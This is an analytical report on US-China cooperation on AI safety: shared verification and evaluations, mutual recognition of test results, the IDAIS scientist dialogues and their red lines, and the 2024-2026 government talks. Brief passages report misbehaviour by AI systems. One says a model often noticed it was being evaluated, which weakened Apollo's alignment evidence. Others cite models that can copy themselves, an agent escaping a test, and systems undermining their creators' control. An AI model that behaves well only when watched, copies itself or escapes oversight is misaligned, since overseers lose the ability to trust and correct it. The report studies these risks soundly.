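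Verification means checking a claim that somebody has made about an AI system or the computers behind it. If a developer says that it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier checks only whether that is true. The partners can limit the claims to facts that both already know, so the check teaches them little about building better AI. Rivals also have a reason to develop verification tools together, because a country is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped to build. But inspectors who count the chips in a data centre would also see its security systems, and a partner could build in a flaw that later let it fake compliance. One proposal is to develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

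Evaluations score worse because a good test of a dangerous skill has to bring out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing this, known as elicitation, can also improve products. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. Evaluations also differ too much for a single rating to describe them all. Testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents may involve many military secrets, while testing how often a chatbot spreads falsehoods involves none.

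Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. A partner could use the shared computers to train a dangerous model, and linking national systems may require each side to describe its own. The rating looks too harsh for some software. Bucknall and colleagues themselves say that evaluation programs probably reveal nothing sensitive, including the British institute's Inspect, which Shanghai AI Lab has already used.

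The ratings cover only the dangers of joint work, not how much good it would do, so an area could score well even if work on it would be useless. They also leave out research on training methods, where safety and competition are hardest to separate.

### What rivals have shared before

Bucknall and colleagues take their historical cases mainly from the Cold War and its aftermath. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

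The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe it, but limited what they could learn. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own, and the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. An AI inspector could work under similar limits, using an instrument that reported only how much computing power a data centre had used.

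Rivals have also pooled money and skills. The United States and Russia are partners in the International Space Station, and several competing powers are building the ITER fusion reactor together. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. These problems are a reason not to begin cooperation on AI safety with an expensive joint laboratory.

The permissive action links that Washington described to Moscow in the 1960s were simple devices. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including failed attempts. Ding found that more complex safety technology required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Much AI safety research is probably complex in this way, since it is hard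 to explain how to supervise an AI agent without explaining how the agent works. Governments also ran the nuclear programmes, whereas companies own most of the secrets in frontier AI.

### Where American and Chinese documents agree

A topic can be safe to share and still interest only one side. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that both countries already cared about. Saad Siddiqui was also a lead author of the paper on rivals, so the two studies are not independent.

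The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. Thirteen of the Chinese documents came from companies, and most of the others came from the state or the Party. Nine of the American documents came from the executive branch and three from the leading AI companies. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country said to its own public.

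Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line in the original. They labelled 430 relevant passages, each with the risk it discussed or the remedy it proposed, using categories adapted from AGORA, the American archive of AI policy documents. For each category, two authors separately judged whether the countries agreed strongly, moderately or weakly, then discussed their differences. The team did not calculate how consistently the coders had applied the labels, a common check in this kind of research, so another team might reach somewhat different ratings.

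Agreement was strong on two risks: that users know too little about the system they are dealing with, and that the system is unreliable. It was also strong on two remedies: using AI to improve safety, and bringing companies, academics and officials together. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations, adversarial testing and watermarks, among other topics. It was weak on privacy, risk assessments, liability and the disclosure of information.

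The two countries' approaches differ widely on some of the topics rated moderate. Both worried about AI and chemical weapons, but CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank that tests models, put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-builder could already find on the internet. A tester following the Chinese approach counts forbidden answers, while one following the American approach compares people who have the model with people who do not. Neither could make much use of the other's results on chemical safety. The tests for misuse in dangerous fields that CAICT added in 2026 may have narrowed this gap.

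The two countries also had different reasons for outside audits. American companies had promised the White House independent testing, while an Alibaba paper described evaluation by a neutral third party as an option for firms that could not do it themselves.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the topics among forums. Governments would discuss tests related to national security and how to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would deal with reliability, robustness and adversarial testing as ordinary product safety issues. Private experts would take on newer ideas, such as using AI to evaluate AI.

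### Why matching documents prove little

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how officials carry out a policy, so two governments with the same written policy can still act differently. Some of their agreement also commits neither government to anything. Both said they wanted to work with other countries on AI, but the researchers doubted that such broad statements amounted to real overlap.

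Policy texts can also change quickly. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The authors expect American policy to keep some of the same priorities, but the comparison describes policy in spring 2024. In China, one 2024 version of TC260's safety standard for generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

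The topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones where talks would do the most good. If they already agree on reliability, they may have little to discuss, but different ideas of what it means to test an AI model for chemical weapons risks could lead to a serious misunderstanding.

### Three proposals

Researchers from both countries could write a shared vocabulary for AI incidents without disclosing real accidents, exchanging code or giving anyone access to a model. All four risks are therefore small, and rivals can start this kind of work at once. The main concern is the politics of the definitions, because Chinese drafters might want politically forbidden text to count as an incident.

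The wording also needs care for technical reasons. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, defines an AI incident as an event that causes harm such as injury, property loss or disruption to critical infrastructure. An agent's escape from a test might not count if it damaged nothing, although safety researchers would badly want to hear about it. A useful vocabulary would include such near misses.

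Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal from a session in Shanghai to let each country keep its own laws and translate its incident reports into a common form, with standard incident types and levels of urgency. The proposal borrowed from private international law, the rules for cases that involve several legal systems.

A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is much harder for rivals to share. Researchers usually call this an uplift study, in which some participants work with the model and others work without it. The tasks could reveal which steps the testers consider hardest, which would help someone build a weapon. A hostile developer could also use the scores to measure its progress towards a more dangerous model. If the partners tested each other's unreleased models, they would also have to worry about theft.

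The partners could still agree on the design of the study and on how much help is too much, while keeping their own tasks secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and adds that competitors may find it in their interest to share such thresholds. But neither side could check whether the other's tasks were difficult enough.

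The third proposal is a training method that makes models more obedient. An obedient model is more likely to stop when its developer tells it to, and it is a better product, but it will carry out the orders of a criminal or a secret police force just as reliably. The method would advance AI in general and would most help the side that did not yet have anything like it. Its details would probably be trade secrets. Rivals should not develop such a method together unless they would have published it anyway. They could share a test of whether an agent obeys an order to shut down, because the test can reveal a problem in a model without revealing how to train a better one.

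### Recognising each other's test results

Mutual recognition means each side accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Governments do this for many ordinary products, which saves manufacturers from paying for the same test twice. For AI safety, it would also let each country use the other's warnings about a model.

On 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen urged TC260's working group on AI safety to explore mutual recognition as one example of closer international cooperation, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's priorities for the year do not include it, so his call is closer to a suggestion than a plan. Zhou also sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai that July favoured an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

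Results are hard to recognise at present because testers work in different ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that without standard methods for attacking and scoring models, others can hardly verify or reproduce the evidence. An agent with a web browser and ten attempts will usually do better than one with no tools and a single attempt, so a score means little by itself. Casper and colleagues list what an evaluation report should document:

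- the exact version of the system
- the environment in which it worked and how it interacted with it
- the task
- the elicitation procedure
- what counted as success
- the assumptions that connect the behaviour in the test to a risk in the real world

Each side would also have to name the models it tests. CAICT usually doesn't, and a foreign institute can't recognise a result for an unnamed model. Reports should state who ran the test, because Shanghai AI Lab both develops and evaluates models.

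The developer could keep its model's weights and its security arrangements secret. The partners could publish sample questions from ordinary safety tests and hide the rest, but for tests on biological weapons they would have to hide nearly all the tasks and some of the elicitation procedure. Bucknall and colleagues describe early trials of secure computing environments that protect test questions during an evaluation. They also discuss audits that let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. Researchers hope to do this with cryptographic proofs that do not reveal the model.

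A partner who wanted to cheat could invent a score, train the model on the test questions, or test a cautious model and release a different one. If the model is open-weight, the other side can download it and repeat the test, which would expose an invented score. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 without a Chinese partner. To find out whether a developer had trained its model on the test questions, the other side could write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model scored much lower on them. If the testers recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights, anyone could check whether the developer had released the same model they tested.

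These checks are weaker for closed models. A partner can repeat a test through the developer's interface but can't see which weights produced the answers. If a company uses a model only in-house, outsiders may never notice a false report. The partners would therefore do best to begin with reliability and robustness tests on open-weight models. Both countries' documents cover these topics, and a false result is easy to detect when the weights are open. The partners would also need a margin of error and a procedure for repeating disputed tests, since two honest laboratories will sometimes get different results.

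### Safety research also improves products

Critics object that almost anything that makes AI safer also makes it easier to sell. Casper and colleagues write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often have little or no downside for the parties, but they also unintentionally support the critics. They describe worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and a company that removes those obstacles will sell more agents. Reliability is therefore one of the most commercially valuable topics, and it is also one of those on which American and Chinese documents overlap most.

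Casper and colleagues reply by comparing AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison works for companies, which all lose business when passengers are afraid to fly. It is less convincing for a government that worries about what the rival's army could do with better AI.

Refusing to collaborate doesn't keep a method from a rival if researchers are going to publish it anyway, because the rival will get it whether or not its scientists helped write the paper. Partners have good reason to withhold unpublished training methods, which they can leave out of joint work, but little reason to withhold a list of incident types. People who work closely together also learn things that never appear in a paper, such as which approaches failed, so a joint laboratory is riskier than two laboratories that run the same public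 test separately.

### Partners may learn to pass the tests

The other main objection is that a partner who knows the test can prepare for it. This happens even without exchange between rivals. Casper and colleagues note that developers regularly game new benchmarks or do so well on them that the scores stop being informative.

Bucknall and colleagues think that chasing scores can even help when the test measures safety. A company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests to pass the test will have a more cautious model, provided it also refuses requests that were not in the test. Hidden questions can show whether it does. But a rival can use elicitation techniques directly to get more out of its own systems, so partners should describe these techniques only in enough detail for the result to make sense.

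The model may also recognise the test. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model frequently remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that its tests therefore could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with its developer's intentions. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, an honest laboratory will report a good result, an honest partner may confirm it, and mutual recognition would then spread the mistake. Neither country gains from being deceived by its own models, so better tests for this behaviour would be a good subject for joint research. However, the partners should not publish every method they use to disguise a test, because a later model could learn from the publication.

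### How later work changes the ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) took up the ideas of Bucknall and colleagues under the name "areas of mutual interest". It listed certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas. Bucknall and colleagues had preferred the first two categories. The 2026 edition adds risk thresholds and calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest.

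More than 100 people contributed to the 2026 edition, including employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That is much broader support than a single academic paper has. But it is not independent confirmation of Ben Bucknall's paper, because Bucknall also contributed to the edition, Sören Mindermann co-wrote the paper and was a lead writer of the edition, and Yoshua Bengio was involved in both.

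*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which Casper and colleagues also cite, examines whether AI safety can be understood as a public good. Everyone benefits from a public good, including those who did not pay for it. To the extent that safety research is a public good, rivals should worry less about the other side copying it and more about each waiting for the other to do the work.

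Verification research can be safe for rivals to do together before its methods are ready to use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could prove to each other that their AI systems had certain properties. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour do not yet work for language models. A government that put verification first because of its good ratings might wait years for a usable result, while two committees could write an incident vocabulary in months.

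*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China share much more sensitive information, namely the locations of their major AI data centres and the capabilities of their unreleased models. Such an exchange would score badly on the question about secrets, because a rival would learn what to attack and how far behind it was. The argument for the exchange is that governments need this information to judge whether a rival is close to building a catastrophically dangerous system, and that sharing it would help prepare for later verification. Ratings that consider only the risks of sharing cannot show whether these benefits would outweigh them.

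The World Internet Conference also wants countries to coordinate model evaluations, verification and incident reporting, but its review of 24 countries suggests that many are not ready. Most had institutions for governing AI but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the others, a shared vocabulary would be of limited use until someone was required to report incidents and an office was responsible for collecting the reports.

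## Dialogues between scientists and other private experts

Prominent Chinese and Western AI scientists have met five times since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known Track 2 channel on the subject. Because participants speak only for themselves, they can sign demands that their governments would not make, but their governments are not obliged to act on them.

### How a private dialogue works

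The Safe AI Forum raises the money for IDAIS, finds a host and invites the guests. It began in 2023 as a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

American foundations pay at least part of the cost. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's policy work, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Chinese institutions co-host the group's meetings in China. They provide access as well as a venue, because an American non-profit would struggle to arrange meetings with senior Chinese officials by itself.

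Four scientists founded the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Zhang is a former president of Baidu. The organisers have also invited other computer scientists, governance scholars, former officials and a few people from companies, favouring those whom a minister might agree to meet.

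Many private dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the organization and its partners applied the rule to a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025. Under this rule, a Chinese engineer could admit that his company had no plan for a runaway system, and an American could repeat this without naming him. But the rule does not protect the engineer from China's secrecy laws.

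Participants who want a joint text usually discuss the subject before they start drafting. The statement from the IDAIS meeting in Venice drew on sessions about early-warning thresholds, safety institutes and verification. Every signatory has to be able to defend the text at home, so drafters tend to leave out anything one side could not sign.

The text can then reach officials in several ways. The scientists may hand it over in person, as they did in Beijing and Shanghai. Some participants, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed three of the statements, also advise governments. Well-known guests get their own meetings with officials. In July 2025 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summary does not show which risks they discussed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chen learned anything from the meeting.

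### Five meetings, from Ditchley Park to London

The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, four of them from institutions in mainland China. They wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They asked governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They wanted "red lines" that, if crossed, would require a developer to shut down a system and all its copies immediately. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

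The Ditchley group had not said where the red lines should be. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
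- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Countries would write these limits into their own rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result of an international audit of those rules. The signatories included Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (Z.ai), and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but this is the organisers' account, and enthusiasm at a private meeting does not commit anyone to act.

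In Venice in September 2024, the group worked on how to enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and audit their regulations. The full recommendations, reprinted in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), would make testing depend on how dangerous a model might be. A model below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited tests, while the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the design makes harm unlikely. The demand for a third of research spending became a long-term target for a set of global funds. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the first signatory who worked for a leading American developer.

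The Shanghai meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, focused on deception by AI systems. The scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had mostly described future dangers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises three requests: mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring by developers, verifiable global red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design. An international body would coordinate standards and verification for the red lines.

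Two employees of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed the Shanghai statement, which tied it more closely to the Chinese state than earlier statements. Zhou Bowen took part in the meeting, which his laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, co-hosted. IDAIS lists two of his researchers as signatories, but not him.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as a later danger, and wrote that the trouble in hacking should serve as a warning of it.

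The London requests are also more practical. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They would put these in a "legal compact", because voluntary promises alone would not be enough. Trusted defenders would get early access to strong models to repair vulnerabilities first. For open-weight models, developers would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. The signatories wanted rules requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders, and they gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination.

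The London text includes neither red lines nor the spending target. The scientists had moved from seeking to forbid certain abilities to seeking to slow their spread. This probably improves their chances with Beijing, if Graylin is right about the regulators' priorities. But it also means the group's most recent statement does little to address the danger that brought its founders together.

The two language versions also differ. An English footnote defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, which more clearly excludes a hacker hired by a ministry. The English version mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the Chinese version mentions hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of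 lives. The discrepancy in the figures looks like a translator's mistake, but the footnote concerns a dispute between the two governments that anyone turning the text into policy would have to settle first.

### Tsinghua and Brookings on military AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Fu Ying, now CnAISDA's main spokesperson, led the Chinese side. John Allen, a retired general and then president of Brookings, led the American side in the early years. The participants, mainly security scholars and former officials, discuss what armed forces should not leave to AI, a subject IDAIS has largely avoided.

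They have also worked on shared definitions. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. If the two governments banned "autonomous weapons" without noticing this difference, the Americans would think the ban covered a large class of weapons, and the Chinese almost none.

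It is hard to tell what such talks have changed. The two presidents' November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons is close to the dialogue's subject. But Washington had already adopted that rule for its own nuclear forces in 2022, so the agreement could have come about without the dialogue.

The Tsinghua centre is also interested in civilian systems. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Chinese and American scientists should work out together which abilities to test, what evidence to require before deployment and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing a model's weights. Dong concedes that politics will still affect where people draw red lines and whose test data they use.

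American and Chinese biosecurity experts have a separate channel. Their dialogue in Beijing in November 2025 led to a joint statement by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The two organisations called for more cooperation to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from misusing modern biology. IDAIS took up much the same concern in London five months later.

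### Reports that scientists write together

A joint report can avoid some of these disputes because its authors mainly have to agree on evidence. Two senior Chinese scientists, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, took part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text, so their participation does not mean they approved every sentence. The report summarises research and does not recommend particular policies, which makes it much easier for people from rival countries to contribute. However, officials cannot learn from it what Chinese scientists would like Beijing to do.

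The Singapore Consensus covers research priorities. Xue Lan, Yao, Zhang and Brian Tse of Concordia AI sat on the steering committee of the 2026 edition with Bengio and Russell (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, 2026). The contributors treat "interruptibility" and human oversight as principles for people who build and run AI systems. By contrast, the IDAIS scientists in Beijing had wanted to keep systems that crossed a red line off the market. People can agree that engineers should study how to interrupt a model without agreeing on who may order them to interrupt one.

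Chinese authors had the most control over a report published in November 2025 by the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the project, and around 40 experts contributed, but everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese research institution or the conference. The foreign participants supplied material or comments. None of the listed contributors came from an American university or AI company.

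Zeng, Wang and colleagues did not need American consent for *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, so they could call for putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and criticise "some countries" for export controls and "technological blockades". The phrase "some countries" plainly refers to the United States. IDAIS left this dispute out of its London statement.

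The safety proposals in the report go further than most official texts. Concordia AI describes plans for shared cross-border tests and an emergency procedure for suspending risky experiments or stopping a model's deployment. Concordia thinks the report could influence the CAC because of the regulator's ties to the conference. Concordia also notes that official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

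### Tracing ideas into official texts

An official who uses the same words as a group of scientists did not necessarily take them from the scientists, and sometimes the dates rule this out. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Ditchley group's demand for rapid shutdown procedures sounds similar, but the group met three months after Zhang spoke.

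Early-warning thresholds have a similar history. The Venice signatories, who included researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, asked for them in September 2024, and the laboratory's framework of July 2025 has a "yellow line" that works in much the same way. However, Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen had already proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024. The signatories may have taken the idea from his laboratory, or both may have borrowed it from the safety policies of American companies.

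A better candidate is the first version of TC260's safety framework, which appeared six months after the Beijing meeting. Its warnings about self-copying and power-seeking match the first two Beijing red lines. But safety researchers had written about both dangers for years, so TC260 could have taken them from many other sources.

The other parallels are looser. The Venice group wanted countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks, and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes plans for mutually recognised safety tests, but trade officials have used mutual recognition for decades. The plan came out on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so the Shanghai statement can hardly have shaped it. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) addresses threats to critical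 infrastructure, as the London signatories had done in April, but by then every large government had its own reasons to worry about AI hacking.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later official negotiations. That may be true, but confirming it would require a draft, a memoir or an official's recollection that shows where the negotiated wording came from. No such evidence is publicly known for any of these examples.

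The influence of these dialogues is easier to trace through the people involved than through shared phrases. Zeng Yi signed the Venice statement, which asked for emergency agreements between states, and a year later he co-led the report that proposed an emergency procedure at the Chinese regulator's conference. This is a plausible way for ideas from a private meeting to reach an official audience. CAICT's case is less encouraging, because it published the report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority four months after two of its employees signed the Shanghai statement.

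### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of Track 2 often point to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet about the danger of nuclear weapons, and the first conference was held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels credits them with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, among others. But he does not trace how any of the treaties came about, and he co-founded the institute that hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, so he had a reason to present this kind of dialogue favorably.

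Historians know of an idea that went from Pugwash to a head of government. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in Britain proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept these "black boxes" in a letter to President Kennedy. The two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow as well, and the 1963 test ban treaty left out both underground tests and the stations.

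Agreement on limiting missile defences took longer. In 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper arguing for such limits at a Pugwash conference in India. Soviet participants were unconvinced at first, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended the systems when he met President Johnson in 1967. In 1972 Moscow signed a treaty to limit them. Repeated talks with American scientists may have helped change Soviet minds, but the defences were also expensive and did not work well, and American officials had been making the same argument directly to Soviet leaders.

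Pugwash participants also had advantages that few AI scientists share. Jerome Wiesner attended the 1960 Moscow conference shortly before becoming Kennedy's science adviser. Many others had worked on their governments' weapons, so they knew the secrets that negotiators cared about. In AI, companies hold most of the secrets, and IDAIS's signatory lists from 2023 to 2025 include nobody who worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

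### Three complaints about private dialogues

Sceptics complain that the participants already agreed before they arrived. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, was struck by how much the participants agreed, Silicon UK reported. At least eight members of the Singapore Consensus's steering committee had also signed an IDAIS statement, so the two groups' texts are not separate evidence.

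The organisers can answer that people who agree on a general danger still have a lot to settle. The signatories wanted red lines at Ditchley, then had to decide which ones in Beijing. The organisers have also brought in company executives and employees of a Chinese ministry's think tank, who have more to lose from strict rules than professors do. This answers part of the complaint, but it would be more convincing if the next meeting included the regulators at the CAC or the people who run OpenAI's and DeepSeek's laboratories.

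Chinese experts have signed on to many proposals that Beijing has never adopted, despite the complaint that they cannot depart from official positions. One proposal called for an international audit of a country's AI rules to decide its access to global markets. In November 2025, the Chinese experts in the biosecurity dialogue discussed the risks of AI in biology. A government white paper on arms control that month mentioned AI in connection with chemical weapons but not biological ones, although other Chinese bodies had already raised the biological risk.

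The omissions in the joint texts show the limits more clearly. The London statement covers attacks by criminals and terrorists but contains no request that either government restrain its own hackers. The drafters may have thought such a request hopeless, and American participants could have found it just as awkward as Chinese ones. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were not free to speak their minds either, but they could listen and report home. Listening and reporting home is still useful even if a Chinese participant says nothing his government would dislike.

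The lack of follow-up is harder to excuse. Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about the risks, and even the more precise Beijing statement didn't name anyone to decide whether a system had crossed a red line. Within nine months, Fudan's scientists reported that some models could copy themselves, but no country stopped those models as a result. The heads of Zhipu and of ByteDance's research had signed a text that put the burden of proof on developers, but neither company was on METR's 2025 list of published safety policies.

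Supporters can reply that the dialogues are cheap, since the known grants from the two foundations total about $1.6 million. The contacts also continue between statements. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a March 2026 visit by Fynn Heide, the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, who discussed safety research with Yao and his colleagues. If a serious accident happened, an American scientist who had met Yao five times could call him the same day, and Yao would know which officials to tell.

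## Government talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have held two rounds of talks on AI risks, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one alongside trade negotiations in September 2026. By late November 2026 they had a statement on nuclear weapons, an unwritten understanding about military AI, and an agreement to set up an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Neither had published rules for using the channel.

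### Geneva and the break that followed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to start talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two accounts of the meeting. The Americans called it "candid and constructive" and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on chips. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in global AI governance, which the Americans did not endorse. The officials did not issue a joint statement or start a joint project.

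That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats this as a result of the Geneva talks. Their statement on nuclear weapons does not define human control, and the leaders agreed on no way to verify it. A commander given two minutes to approve a strike recommended by a machine could arguably still comply. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and detailed risk controls for such systems, and bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia.

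The two governments agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of talks, but Biden left office before it took place. Many people expected Trump to revive the talks. According to Geopolitechs, his administration showed little interest, and its negotiations with China on AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Officials from the two countries did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

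### The trade negotiators take over

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, which he said were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

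Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader, a "race to the top" on safety in which both sides would "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

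On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mainly about trade and has one sentence on AI. According to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) reported that the proposal still needed the president's approval. Trump then wrote on social media that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts Trump's post with Xi's remark at the White House on 24 September that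 AI must always remain under human control.

The summit nearly ended without a result on AI. On 25 September, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote that the presidents had finished without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). Late that night, the White House announced in a fact sheet both the incident channel and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet next by November.

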